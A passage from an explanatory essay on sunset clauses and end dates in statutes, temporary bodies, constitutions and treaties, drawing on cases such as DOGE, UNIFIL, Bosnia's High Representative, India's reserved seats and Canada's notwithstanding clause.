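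The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares Congress's cost estimates, publishes a list of these expired authorizations. For 2025 it counted 457, covering programs that received about $500 billion, or roughly a quarter of what Congress appropriates in a year. The largest is veterans' medical care, which still receives funding even though its authorization expired in 1998.

House and Senate rules discourage spending on a program without a current authorization, and a member can object to such spending. But each chamber can set these procedural rules aside, and the House routinely does so when it takes up a spending bill. Once the bill becomes law, the agency can spend the money, because an appropriation is normally enough authority by itself.

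An expiring authorization, like other end dates, is supposed to prompt a regular review. But the threat of expiry is weak, because a different committee controls the money and the program loses nothing if the committee that oversees it fails to finish its reauthorization bill. The long list of expired authorizations suggests that many committees no longer try very hard to finish these bills.

A program can be on the list even though Congress still wants it. In November 2024 Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy, whom Trump had chosen to lead a cost-cutting effort, named more than $500 billion of unauthorized spending as a target. That total included veterans' medical care. Congress had voted to fund these programs every year, which is better evidence of what it wanted than an expiry date from the 1990s.

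To give such a date more force, a drafter has to tie it to funding. In 2016, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican, proposed a bill under which programs with expired authorizations would lose part of their budget at first and close after three years unless Congress renewed them. The bill, which Congress did not pass, would have threatened veterans' hospitals and obscure grants alike, so its drafters would have needed to decide which programs could safely stop.

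### Britain's plan to end thousands of laws at once

The British government faced that problem on a larger scale. When Britain left the European Union, it kept thousands of EU rules in domestic law to avoid gaps. In September 2022 Jacob Rees-Mogg, then business secretary, introduced a bill under which most of these rules would expire at the end of 2023 unless ministers saved or replaced them. Ministers could postpone the date for some rules until June 2026. The bill exempted acts of Parliament, but it covered the regulations on paid holidays, compensation for delayed air passengers and much of food safety.

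The government did not know how many laws were due to expire. Its public list grew from about 2,400 entries in mid-2022 to about 4,800 by May 2023 as officials found more. Laws that nobody had found would have expired along with those that ministers meant to drop. Parliament would not have voted on either kind, because a law would have lapsed unless ministers acted to keep it.

Supporters of the bill argued that departments would never review so many rules without a deadline. The deadline did produce a much better inventory, but Kemi Badenoch, by then the responsible minister, said it had led officials to focus on which laws to preserve when they should have been working on reform. In May 2023 she replaced the general expiry with a list of about 600 laws, many already obsolete, that would end that December. Everything else would stay unless the government changed it later.

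The new version reversed the default rule, so an oversight would leave a law in force. It also let legislators and the public see in advance which laws would expire. One broad expiry remained, covering certain rights that came directly from EU treaties and court rulings, and ministers had to write new regulations to keep some protections on equal pay and holiday pay. Australia avoids part of the problem because its ten-year limit runs from each regulation's entry in a public register, so officials know which ones are due to expire.

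### A checklist for the expiry date

A drafter can start by finding the subject of the sentence that contains the date. It may be an activity, the law that permits it, or only the money that Congress may provide. The drafter can then read every exception and calculate the last day anyone could lawfully use the power. If Congress had limited orders under Section 702 to 90 days after repeal, collection would have had to stop on September 10, 2026.

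The same exercise should cover duties as well as powers, since people may depend on a payment or a safety rule in the expiring law. These duties may need to continue after the agency that performs them has wound down.

| Check | What to look for | What to write |
|---|---|---|
| Savings clause | Phrases such as "except as provided in", and orders that can outlast the law | A final date for all saved orders, and a ban on issuing long ones just before expiry |
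| Substitute powers | Older laws or executive powers that allow the same activity | A description of the activity itself, and a ban on continuing it under another power |
| Funding | Whether the date ends the program or only the authorization to fund it | A ban on spending money on the activity after the date, except to close it |
| Data already held | Whether the limits on searching and sharing end before the records do | A date for deletion, with the limits in force until then |
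| Duties people rely on | Payments, medical care, safety rules and reports that would stop | A list of the duties that continue, who performs them and who pays |

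## Closing a temporary body: a fixed date or a finished task

A law can close a temporary body on a fixed date or when the body finishes its task. A date is easy to check, but whoever sets it has to guess how long the work will take, so the body may close too early. Closing the body when its task is finished avoids that guess, but someone has to decide when that is, and the people who know the work best may lose their posts if they say it is done.

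| Body | Job | What was meant to end it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution Trust Corporation | Sell off failed American savings banks | A date | Closed in 1995, a year early |
| UN administration of East Timor | Govern until independence | A task, then a date | Closed in 2002 |
| High Representative in Bosnia | Oversee the 1995 peace agreement | A date, then a list of conditions | Still open |
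| Residual mechanism for the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals | Finish the courts' remaining work | A review every two years | Continued at every review through 2024 |
| UN force in Cyprus | Prevent renewed fighting | A short term, renewable | Renewed since 1964 |
| UN force in Lebanon | Monitor the south of the country | A final date | Due to stop operating on December 31, 2026 |
| Department of Government Efficiency | Cut US federal spending and staff | A date | Closed in 2026, though some of its work continues |

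### Two bodies that closed

Hundreds of American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made home loans, failed in the 1980s. In 1989 Congress created the Resolution Trust Corporation to take over failed associations, protect their insured depositors and sell their assets, and required it to close by the end of 1996. In 1993 Congress gave the corporation its last funding and, in the same act, made the closing date a year earlier. By the time the corporation closed on December 31, 1995, it had dealt with 747 institutions holding about $400 billion in assets.

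Outsiders could track its progress by the number of institutions and the dollar value of property still unsold. Congress also stopped giving it new work before it closed. From July 1995, newly failed associations went to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the permanent agency that insures bank deposits, so the temporary body's workload could only shrink. Many of its staff had come from the FDIC and could return there, and others had held short appointments from the start.

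The Resolution Trust Corporation had not quite finished its task when it closed. Roughly $8 billion in assets, about 2 percent of the original total, passed to the FDIC, along with lawsuits that ran for more than a decade. If closure had depended only on finishing the task, those lawsuits could have kept the corporation open into the 2000s.

The UN set up and later closed a temporary government in East Timor. After the territory voted to leave Indonesia in 1999, the Security Council gave a UN administrator full legislative and executive power. The first mandate ran to January 2001, but the Council extended it twice because the country was not ready. Once the East Timorese had elected leaders and a timetable, the Council set the handover for independence day, May 20, 2002. The new government took power that day, and a smaller UN mission took over security and lent about 100 civilian experts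 to the ministries.

The UN never governed there again after that handover, but it did have to return. Fighting broke out within the army and police in 2006, a year after the peacekeepers had left, and a new UN mission stayed until the end of 2012. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, suggested that the UN tended to leave such places too soon. But keeping a UN government in place would have been a poor way to guard against that risk, since the Council could send police and soldiers back without taking over the ministries again.

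In both cases the successor wanted the job or already had the staff to do it. The UN's officials in East Timor could also move to the follow-on mission, to other UN posts or back to their home governments. Closure was easier, too, because the savings crisis was over and the East Timorese wanted to govern themselves, so good drafting was only part of the reason the two bodies closed.

### How Bosnia's High Representative outlasted its closing date

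The Dayton agreement ended the Bosnian war in 1995 and created a High Representative to oversee the civilian side of the peace. The High Representative can impose laws and remove officials (Xinhua, *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative*, 2026). The Peace Implementation Council, a group of governments and international organizations, supervises the office, and the Council's Steering Board chooses the High Representative.

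In 2006 the board planned to close the office on June 30, 2007. As the date approached, it judged Bosnia too unstable and gave the office another year. In February 2008 it dropped the date and set five objectives and two conditions instead. Bosnia met one condition within months by signing an agreement with the European Union. The second condition was that the board judge the situation satisfactory. Some of the objectives, such as entrenching the rule of law, have no obvious end point.

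One objective was to settle which level of government owns the property of the former Yugoslav state. Sarajevo Times' *Crishock after the PIC Session* (2026) reports that on December 2, 2026 the acting High Representative, Louis Crishock, was still arguing over who could settle it. The 18-year delay has causes beyond the staff's self-interest. Several objectives depend on Bosnian politicians who disagree about the office, so any group that wants it to stay open can help by refusing to compromise. The governments on the board also have reason to be cautious because they would get the blame if Bosnia broke down after the office closed.

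By 2026 support for the office had weakened. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, confirmed that the EU wanted it closed, as did the United States, according to Dnevnik.ba's *Europa i Amerika žele zatvaranje OHR-a* (2026). Britain still backed a High Representative with full powers. The High Representative, Christian Schmidt, announced his resignation in May, and the board failed to agree on a successor in June. It failed again on July 14, at its third meeting on the subject, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Vijeće za provođenje mira u BiH i dalje bez dogovora*.

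The office stayed open during the vacancy because the default was for it to continue under an acting head. Federalna's *Ambasada Rusije u BiH* (2026) reports that talks on a new appointment were continuing in early December, while Russia maintained that Bosnia had no High Representative and called for the office to close as soon as possible. Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026) reports that Christopher Geidt, a member of Britain's House of Lords, has proposed appointing one last High Representative with a single task and a clear deadline. This would restore the date the board dropped in 2008 and replace its long list with one task that is easier to check.

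### Tasks with no natural end

The UN Security Council set up courts in the 1990s to try crimes committed in the Yugoslav wars and the Rwandan genocide. In 2010 it created a small successor, the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals, to take over their remaining work, and described it as temporary. Its initial term was four years from July 2012. Since then it has continued for two years at a time, following a review, unless the Council decides otherwise.

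This wording reverses the usual sunset default. If the Council cannot agree, the mechanism stays open, and any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution to close it.

Its task also changed as the cases ran out. The last fugitives were dead or in custody by 2024, but the mechanism still had to protect witnesses, keep the archives and supervise prison sentences. Some prisoners are serving life, so their supervision ends only when they die or are released. In 2024 the Council asked for options for moving such work elsewhere. That is better than waiting until every task is finished, because the archives, sentence supervision and witness protection can each go to a different body.

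The UN force in Cyprus began in March 1964 with a three-month mandate, after fighting between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. The Security Council has since renewed it more than 100 times. The mandate expires unless the Council renews it, so a single permanent member could end the mission with a veto, but none has objected strongly enough to do so. Cyprus and Greece pay a large part of the cost, which gives other countries less reason to object.

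The peacekeeping mission's task is to prevent fighting from recurring on the island. A quiet year could mean that the peacekeepers are preventing fighting or that the island no longer needs them. The only sure way to find out is to withdraw them, which could be deadly if they are still needed. A political settlement would be a clearer end point, but the mission cannot bring one about by itself, and critics have long suspected that its presence makes the lack of a settlement easier to live with.

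### A final date for the Lebanon mission

The UN force in southern Lebanon (UNIFIL) dates from 1978 and for most of its history looked as permanent as the one in Cyprus. In August 2025 France proposed a routine one-year renewal, but the United States pressed for an end to the mission (This Is Beirut, *Security Council Grants Final Extension of UNIFIL’s Mandate*). The Security Council then voted unanimously to extend the mandate "for a final time" until December 31, 2026, and to withdraw the force within a year after that (UN Peacekeeping, *Security Council Extends UNIFIL's Mandate*, 2025).

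The renewal rule was the same as for Cyprus, but this time a country with a veto wanted the mission to stop and could credibly refuse any resolution without an end date.

The Lebanese army was supposed to take over. The Council also asked the Secretary-General for follow-on options by June 1, 2026, as Security Council Report's *S/RES/2790* (2025) notes. But in March 2026 Israel and the armed group Hezbollah went to war again, and Israel occupied large parts of the south. In late November the 7,500 peacekeepers were preparing to start leaving on January 1 with no agreed successor, according to Naharnet's *UNIFIL preparing to leave south Lebanon with still no plan* (2026). About 11,000 people in the occupied area depended on the peacekeepers' convoys to reach the rest of the country.

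UNIFIL's closing date was chosen in 2025, so it could not take account of the 2026 war. Lebanon wants the force to stay, and France is drafting a resolution that would let it keep some duties (Ali, 2026, *France drafting UN resolution to extend some UNIFIL duties, Lebanese PM says*). American officials are open to a different form of international force, possibly civilian or private, but Lebanon rejects a private contractor. In November the Council reaffirmed its support for UNIFIL, but its president declined to say whether that support extended beyond December 31 (Naharnet, 2026, *UN reaffirms support for force in southern Lebanon*).

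Whether the date is a mistake depends partly on what the mission was achieving. Israel calls the mission a failure because Hezbollah built up its weapons while the peacekeepers were there. The peacekeepers say they helped keep 17 years of calm before 2023, and many residents feel safer when they see a patrol. The date forced governments to discuss alternatives, which they had rarely done during decades of routine renewals, but it did not make them agree on one. The Council can still renew the mandate, despite the words "for a final time", if the United States consents.

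### What became of the Department of Government Efficiency

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on January 20, 2025, to cut federal spending and staff. The order renamed an existing technology office the U.S. DOGE Service and set up a temporary organization inside it that would terminate on July 4, 2026. Elon Musk, who led the effort, wrote that its final step would be to "delete itself", according to *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th* (Bogardus and Waldman, 2026). The end date also helped the organization qualify for flexible hiring powers and permission to accept volunteers, which federal law gives temporary organizations only if they have a set term of three years or less.

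DOGE's temporary organization formally shut down on schedule (Mion, *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline*, 2026), but by then little of it remained. Musk had left in May 2025, and that November the government's personnel chief, Scott Kupor, said that DOGE "doesn't exist" and was no longer a "centralized entity" (Fortune, 2025). Congress's audit office counted 206 people who had worked on DOGE from within the president's executive office, and at least 128 of them had left those posts by the end of January 2026 (GAO, *DOGE*, 2026).

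Much of DOGE's work moved elsewhere. Kupor's personnel office took over many of its functions, according to The Deep Dive (2025). Several prominent members joined the National Design Studio, another temporary organization, which redesigns government websites. The U.S. DOGE Service has no end date, and in April 2026 the White House asked Congress for $35 million to run it. Its acting head said it largely does the work of the old technology office, but GAO notes that the service and staff in other agencies could continue some of DOGE's initiatives.

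The date therefore closed only the narrowest part of the operation and reversed nothing DOGE had done. Close to 140,000 federal employees, for example, had accepted an offer to resign. A body that exists for 18 months can make changes that last for decades, so a drafter who worries about a temporary body's decisions has to limit what it can decide.

Tying DOGE's closure to a finished task would have worked no better. Its leaders once promised savings of $2 trillion, but DOGE claimed $215 billion. If the order had made that original target the condition for closing, DOGE could have stayed open indefinitely, or closed early by inflating its own figures. The White House budget director told Congress he had no plans for a closing report, so there will be no official final account to check those figures against.

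The closure also weakened oversight of the U.S. DOGE Service, which survived it. Officials at the Office of Government Ethics told GAO that they had no plans to review the service's ethics program in the next four years, because the temporary organization had ended. Ten agencies had already not provided the information GAO requested in time, and the president's executive office had not answered requests for training records and financial disclosures.

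### The wind-down year in Texas

In Texas, an agency that the legislature does not continue may keep operating for up to a year, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission. Texas Impact's *HHS Sunset* explains that the agency keeps its full authority until the year ends, and then its property and records go to another state agency. The Texas Sunset Act also ends the agency's rules after that year unless another law keeps them, preserves cases that have already begun, and requires a reasonable effort to find other state jobs for displaced staff.

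Keeping full authority while an agency closes protects the public. A licensing board, for example, can still discipline a dangerous practitioner and process license renewals. But full authority also leaves officials with all their powers and little reason to care what happens afterward. They could sign long contracts or grant licenses that their successors would have to honor.

The year also gives an agency's supporters time to rescue it. In 2019 the Texas legislature failed to pass a bill to continue the state plumbing board, so the board was due to close. That June, Governor Greg Abbott used his emergency powers to keep it open until 2021, saying that Texas still needed licensed plumbers to rebuild after Hurricane Harvey in 2017. The legislature then continued the board. The rescue may have been sensible, since few people wanted to end plumbing licenses, but the governor used a power unrelated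 to sunset reviews.

The Lebanon resolution is narrower, stopping operations on the end date and allowing the force to perform only the functions the Council listed while it withdraws. The Media Line's *UNIFIL Mandate Extended to 2026 Before Full Withdrawal From Lebanon* reports that a limited guard force then protects UN staff and property while the mission settles its affairs. Such a list suits a body with dangerous powers better than the Texas rule, which suits one that provides a routine service.

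### Writing the trigger

A drafter can choose the date by comparing the harm of closing too early with the harm of closing too late. Suppose closing a year early does four times as much harm as closing a year late. The best date is then when the task has an 80 percent chance of being finished. At that point, keeping the body for another year has an 80 percent chance of doing one unit of harm and a 20 percent chance of preventing four, so the expected harm and benefit are equal. If the body has coercive powers and closing a year late is instead four times as harmful as closing a year early, the date should be when the task has only a 20 percent chance of being finished.

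The calculation is only as accurate as the forecast, which often comes from people who want the body to last. The calculation also treats every surplus year as equally harmful, but a body may gain allies over time and become harder to close.

Using both triggers reduces these problems: the body closes when it finishes its task or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. Bosnia's supervisors instead removed the date and relied on conditions alone. If the date might come too early, the clause can let people who do not work for the body grant one short extension. It should require them to state what work remains and who will do it afterward.

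The test of completion should be something outsiders can count, such as unsold assets or undecided cases. A peace mission can reasonably aim for "stability" or "the rule of law", but these are poor tests for when to close it. The clause should also stop new work some months before the end, as Congress did with the savings banks, and name the successor for each remaining duty. If the successor has to negotiate its own mandate, as in Lebanon, those talks need a deadline well before the old body starts to leave.

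## Putting an end date in a constitution

The governments that supervise Bosnia's High Representative could drop the office's closing date because they had set it themselves. A date in a constitution is usually harder to move because extending it takes an amendment. Most constitutions require more than a simple majority of the legislature to pass one, such as a two-thirds vote, the consent of the states or a referendum.

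Such a rule stops a governing party that lacks the votes from extending the date, but it does not stop an extension that nearly everyone supports, so amending the date can become as routine as renewing a tax break. Some constitutional end dates are also easier to change than they look. Canadian legislatures can renew one kind by ordinary law, and Israel's parliament can change most of the country's constitutional laws by a simple majority.

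| Provision | First end date | What an extension takes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's compulsory power-sharing | 1999 | Two thirds of Parliament | Ended on time |
| US bar on banning slave imports | 1808 | Impossible before 1808 | Ended on time |
| India's reserved seats for Scheduled Castes and Tribes | 1960 | Two thirds of those voting in each house | Extended seven times, now to 2030 |
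| India's nominated Anglo-Indian seats | 1960 | The same | Extended six times, ended in 2020 |
| Swiss federal power to levy its main taxes | Varied, now 2035 | A majority of voters and of cantons | Still in force |
| Canadian overrides of Charter rights | Five years after each begins | An ordinary act | Some renewed, some lapsed |
| Israel's two-year budgets | 2010 | A majority of the Knesset | Repeated until 2018, then revived |

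### Two limits that a majority was waiting to end

In 1993 South Africa's white minority government and the African National Congress (ANC) agreed on an interim constitution for the first years after apartheid. A year earlier Joe Slovo, a leader of the Communist Party, an ANC ally, had proposed a sunset clause under which the ANC would share power for a fixed number of years and then govern alone if it had the votes.

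Under the interim constitution, any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim a proportional share of cabinet posts for five years. In the 1994 election the ANC won 252 seats. The National Party (NP), which had run the apartheid state, won 82, and the Inkatha Freedom Party won 43. The NP's leader, F. W. de Klerk, became a deputy president under Nelson Mandela. But the NP had no veto, because the constitution only called for a "consensus-seeking spirit" in the cabinet.

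In May 1996 Parliament, sitting as the constitutional assembly, approved a permanent constitution that did not require power-sharing after 1999. De Klerk announced the next day that the NP would leave the government for the opposition, but Inkatha stayed. The smaller parties' right to cabinet posts ended on schedule in 1999, and the ANC then chose to keep Inkatha in the cabinet.

The balance of power contributed more to this outcome than the date did. The NP wanted power-sharing to continue, but an extension needed the votes of the ANC, which had no reason to provide them. The date had mattered earlier, during the negotiations, because it limited the concession enough for the ANC to accept it. The amendment rule then protected the smaller parties until 1999, since the ANC held about 63 percent of the seats and needed two thirds to abolish the arrangement early.

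The US Constitution set a similar limit in Article I, which barred Congress from prohibiting the import of enslaved people before 1808. Article V barred any amendment to that clause before then, so neither side could move the date. By 1807 every state except South Carolina had its own ban on the imports. Virginia slaveholders also stood to profit from a national ban, because it would raise the price of the people they sold to other states. Congress passed a national ban in March 1807, and it took effect on January 1, 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed.

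The expiry allowed Congress to ban the slave trade but did not ban it, so it mattered only because a majority was ready to act. Madison had warned the 1787 convention that a 20-year delay would allow all the harm anyone feared from the trade. In the last four of those years, traders landed tens of thousands of captives in South Carolina.

In both countries the limit constrained the people who controlled the legislature, so they had good reason to let it expire on schedule. It was harder for them to respect it until then. A drafter who wants to protect a minority for a fixed period should therefore concentrate on making the limit hard to repeal early.

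### Why India kept some reserved seats and dropped others

India's 1950 constitution reserves seats in the lower house of parliament and the state assemblies for members of the Scheduled Castes, whom other Indians once called untouchables, and the Scheduled Tribes, the country's indigenous peoples. Article 334 originally set the reservations to expire after ten years. Parliament has extended them seven times, by ten years each time, always by constitutional amendment. No member of either house voted against the latest extension, in December 2019.

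The same article set an end date for the seats held for Anglo-Indians, a small community of mixed European and Indian descent. The president could nominate two Anglo-Indians to the lower house, and state governors could nominate one to each assembly. Parliament repeatedly extended these seats along with the others, but it left them out of the 2019 amendment, so they ended in January 2020. The government pointed out that the 2011 census had counted only 296 Anglo-Indians, but community leaders said the true number was far higher.

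The groups differ mainly in how many votes they have. The Scheduled Castes and Tribes make up about a quarter of India's population, and their reserved seats account for 131 of the 543 in the lower house. A party that opposed the extension would lose voters, and many of its members would lose their seats. The government chose the two Anglo-Indian members, and Anglo-Indians were too few to swing a national election.

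Caste discrimination persists, and parties rarely pick Scheduled Caste candidates for unreserved seats, so Parliament may well have been right to extend the reservation all seven times. But the deadline has done little to test this. Article 334 does not require that each vote be preceded by a report on, for example, how many Scheduled Caste candidates win unreserved seats. With such a measure, Parliament could judge whether the reservation was still needed as well as whether it was popular.

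### A tax power that Swiss voters renew

The Swiss federal government began taxing incomes as a wartime measure, and its constitutional power to do so is still temporary, as is its power to levy value-added tax. Together these taxes bring in more than 60 percent of federal revenue. In March 2018, 84 percent of voters and every canton approved extending both powers from the end of 2020 to the end of 2035. The government had first proposed making them permanent, but dropped the idea after opposition during the consultation.

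Voters are unlikely to cut off most of the federal budget, so the vote is a weak test of whether the taxes should exist. The vote has more influence over the terms of the taxes, because the constitution also caps the rates. In 1953 voters rejected a broad reform of federal finances, and a year later they approved a four-year arrangement instead.

The timing of the 2018 vote is worth copying. The vote took place almost three years before the power would have lapsed, which made it safer for voters to say no because there was still time to write a second proposal.

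### Canada's five-year override of rights

Canada's constitution allows renewal without an amendment. Section 33 of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, known as the notwithstanding clause, lets Parliament or a provincial legislature declare that a law operates despite certain rights, including freedom of religion, freedom of expression and equality. As Department of Justice Canada's *Section 33* explains, the declaration lapses after at most five years, but the legislature can re-enact it. If the declaration lapses, the law itself remains, but courts can then strike it down.

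In November 1981, Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau agreed to let legislatures override fundamental freedoms on the condition that every override expire after five years, according to *The Notwithstanding Clause of the Charter* (Brosseau and Dodsworth, 2024).

An override under section 33 expires after five years, the longest a Canadian legislature may normally sit, so a government that passes one must face the voters before it expires. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *What is the notwithstanding clause* (2018) describes this as a chance for the public to challenge the decision. Section 33 does not apply to the right to vote or the limit on a legislature's term, so a government cannot use an override to postpone the election. In 1994 Israel adopted a similar override for the right to choose an occupation. Each use expires after four years, the normal maximum term of the Knesset.

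#### Quebec's overrides

Quebec had refused to sign the 1981 deal, and its Parti Québécois government protested by adding an override to every law. The party lost power in 1985, and the Liberals let the blanket override lapse. In 1988 the Liberals passed their own override to keep English off outdoor commercial signs, after the Supreme Court had ruled against a ban on other languages. When that override reached its five-year limit in 1993, they lifted the ban and required only that French be "markedly predominant". The end date forced the government to either renew the override or change the law, though a UN human rights committee had also put pressure on it by criticizing the ban that year.

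The record since then is less encouraging. In June 2019 Quebec passed Bill 21, which bars teachers, police officers, judges and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work. The government included an override before any court had ruled on the law. Voters re-elected the government with a larger majority in 2022, and in 2024 it renewed the override for another five years. The Liberals objected, but the other two opposition parties supported the extension, according to CTV News' *Quebec cites 'social peace' to extend notwithstanding clause on secularism law* (2024). The renewal, the National Assembly of Québec's *Bill 52* (2024), took effect on June 16, exactly five years after the original law.

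The next decision is due by June 2029. A lapse looks unlikely because the Parti Québécois governs Quebec again, and Premier Paul St-Pierre Plamondon has called on Manitoba's premier to retract remarks about the court ruling on Bill 21 (Della Corte, 2026, *Quebec premier calls on Manitoba’s Wab Kinew to retract Bill 21 remarks*).

Quebec has also shown how a government can get around the link with elections by renewing an override early. The override protecting its 2022 language law was due to expire in 2027, after the October 2026 election. In May 2026 the previous premier, Christine Fréchette, moved to renew it, which would make the Liberals take a position before the election (Global News, *Fréchette to renew Charter override clause for language law as legislature resumes*, 2026). The Liberal leader, Charles Milliard, supported the override, breaking with the party's earlier policy, but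 wanted changes to the law itself (Narcity, *Quebec legislature resumes with new premier*). By June 11 the bill had been through committee (National Assembly of Québec, 2026).

An early renewal puts the issue in front of voters. But a five-year override beginning in the summer of 2026 would last until 2031, so the members elected in October 2026 could serve a full four-year term without voting on it. A drafter can prevent this by allowing renewal only in the last six months before expiry.

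#### Wider use and the 2026 ruling

Outside Quebec, legislatures had used section 33 only three times before 2018. Saskatchewan used it in 2023 to require parental consent before schools use a new name or pronoun for a pupil under 16. In late 2025 Alberta used it to order striking teachers back to work, and then to protect three laws affecting transgender people. Ontario had tried something similar with education workers in 2022, but after unions threatened a much larger strike, public pressure led it to repeal the law within weeks, long before the override would have expired.

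On November 27, 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld most of Bill 21. Six of the seven judges found the override valid, according to the Court's summary of *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026). Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote that a legislature needs neither an earlier court decision nor any substantive justification to use the override, according to CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (2026). The judges struck down only a ban on face coverings for members of the legislature, because it violated democratic rights that section 33 cannot override. Calgary Dispatch's *Supreme Court largely upholds Quebec’s Bill 21* (2026) notes that the decision also matters for Alberta's recent laws. Because there are so few legal limits on an override, its five-year term is now one of the main protections.

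Four judges also accepted that a court may declare that a law violates the Charter while an override keeps it in force. Justice Andromache Karakatsanis wrote that citizens can learn from such declarations how their representatives have "chosen to temporarily override rights and freedoms" (Mach, 2026, *SCC’s Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses*). A declaration would give voters and legislators an independent assessment of the law before each renewal. Congress had no such assessment when it kept renewing Section 215.

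It is unclear whether this part of the ruling binds other courts. Hartery (2026) argues in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding* that only one of the four judges directly faced the question, since the others would have struck down the law on other grounds. Saskatchewan's highest court had already held in the pronoun case that judges may make such declarations (Langlois, *UR Pride case*, 2026). Nine Supreme Court judges will hear the province's appeal in March 2027.

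Even when voters are well informed, an election may be a poor safeguard for minority rights. Supporters of section 33 point out that a legislature must defend an override in public both when it passes one and when it renews it. Critics reply that minorities need constitutional rights most when the majority is against them or indifferent. The five-year limit works best when a government has misjudged public opinion, as may have happened with the sign law. It offers little protection to a Muslim teacher who wears a headscarf if most voters support the ban.

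### Temporary constitutions and temporary amendments

A constitution can have an end date, as Jefferson wanted. Ozan Varol made a more moderate case in *Temporary Constitutions* (2014). People who write a constitution just after a war or revolution don't yet know how its institutions will work, and they may overestimate the dangers they have just faced. If the text expires, their successors can apply what has been learned since and are not bound by their predecessors' preferences. Rivals may also find it easier to compromise on a temporary text, as they did in South Africa.

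An interim constitution can outlast its purpose if it has no fixed end date. Iraq's 1970 interim constitution lasted until the American invasion in 2003. West Germany adopted its Basic Law in 1949 as a provisional text until the country reunified, but Germans kept it in 1990 because it had worked well. A fixed date, however, could leave the country without a constitution if nobody agrees on the next one. The drafter therefore needs a default rule for that case, one that does not reward stalling by the side that prefers the old text.

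Temporary amendments can weaken a constitution that stays in force, as in Israel. Its Basic Laws, which serve as a constitution, require the government to submit a budget every year, and the Knesset dissolves if it does not pass one in time. This gives the opposition a better chance to bring down a government than a vote of no confidence, which takes 61 of the 120 members. In 2009, after an election had delayed that year's budget, Benjamin Netanyahu's new government passed a temporary Basic Law that allowed a single budget for 2009 and 2010. Combining the two years made some sense given the delay, but the Knesset repeated the exception for every budget through 2018.

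Dishon (2018), in *Temporary Constitutional Amendments as a Means to Undermine the Democratic Order*, calls this "abusive temporary constitutionalism". The governing coalition protects itself against its opponents, and it avoids public accountability and judicial review because each change is temporary. In 2013 Moshe Gafni, who had suspected ministers of planning to revive an expired pay cut, promised that "from 2015 onwards there will only be an annual budget", but two more two-year budgets followed.

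In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that the Knesset had misused its power to amend the Basic Laws. It left the existing budget in place but warned against another temporary amendment of this kind, and the government submitted a one-year budget for 2019. Dishon represented the challengers, so he is not a neutral source, but the five consecutive two-year budgets support his argument. The court's warning had limited effect, since Israel adopted two-year budgets again for 2021–22 and 2023–24.

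The Knesset also used a temporary amendment in August 2020 to postpone the budget deadline that would have dissolved it. That December, a second postponement failed by 49 votes to 47, and the Knesset dissolved. A simple majority could have moved the date again, but the coalition partners had fallen out.

Temporary amendments can also be genuine experiments. In 2002 the Knesset temporarily made it harder for members to pass bills that cost money, and it made the rule permanent the next year. Dishon accepts this as a proper trial because the Knesset intended from the start to examine the results before deciding whether to keep the rule.

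If a temporary amendment makes a government harder to remove, it should take effect only after the next election. This makes abuse less tempting, because the other side might be in power by then. A second extension should need a larger majority than the first, so that a coalition cannot make a temporary amendment permanent by itself.

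## Setting the term of a treaty

Within one country, a large enough majority can always move an end date, but a new term for a treaty normally requires the consent of every party. If one side of a two-party treaty refuses, the treaty lapses. Some governments also need more than a simple majority at home. An American president, for example, needs two thirds of the Senate to ratify a new treaty.

The parties can agree on a different renewal rule when they write the treaty, and the choice has large effects.

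| Treaty | First term | What continuing it took | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Coal and Steel Community | 50 years from 1952 | A new agreement among all members | Expired in July 2002 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years from 1970 | A majority of the parties | Extended indefinitely in 1995 |
| Intelsat interim agreements | No fixed term, but a replacement was due by 1970 | Nothing, since they lasted until replaced | Replaced in 1973 |
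| New START | Ten years from 2011 | Both governments, once, for up to five years | Extended once, expired in February 2026 |
| US-Mexico-Canada Agreement | 16 years from 2020 | All three heads of government | In force, not yet renewed |

### Why states choose fixed terms

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, studied a random sample of international agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. In *The Continent of International Law* she reports that the typical agreement has a limited duration. Just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 percent of the economic ones have one. States often follow one fixed-term agreement with another, so these figures do not measure how often cooperation ends.

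*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) explains a fixed term as a form of insurance. Governments cannot foresee how prices, technology or their rivals will change, and may refuse to sign an agreement that could later harm them. Suppose a state expects a trade agreement to be worth $3 billion a year for ten years. For the ten years after that, it is equally likely to gain $3 billion a year or lose $12 billion a year. If the state must stay in for all 20 years, it expects to lose $15 billion. If the agreement has a ten-year term, and both sides renew it only if it is still good for this state, the state expects to gain $45 billion. It would therefore reject the 20-year agreement and sign the ten-year one.

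States can be expected to choose fixed terms more often when they are very uncertain or dislike risk, and less often when renegotiating would take a lot of time and money. Koremenos found strong support for these predictions in her sample.

An end date is useful even though most treaties also let a party withdraw. A government that withdraws has to announce it and take the blame, whereas one that wants a treaty to lapse can do nothing. A short term can also make the first agreement easier to reach. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1998 that governments bargain harder over terms they will have to live with for a long time.

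In investment treaties, "sunset clause" often refers to a savings clause that protects existing investments for 10 or 20 years after the treaty ends, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning in a statute.

### What happened to the Coal and Steel Community

In April 1951, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community. The treaty gave a new body, the High Authority, power over their coal and steel industries for 50 years. The High Authority could tax companies directly, and in a crisis it could limit how much they produced.

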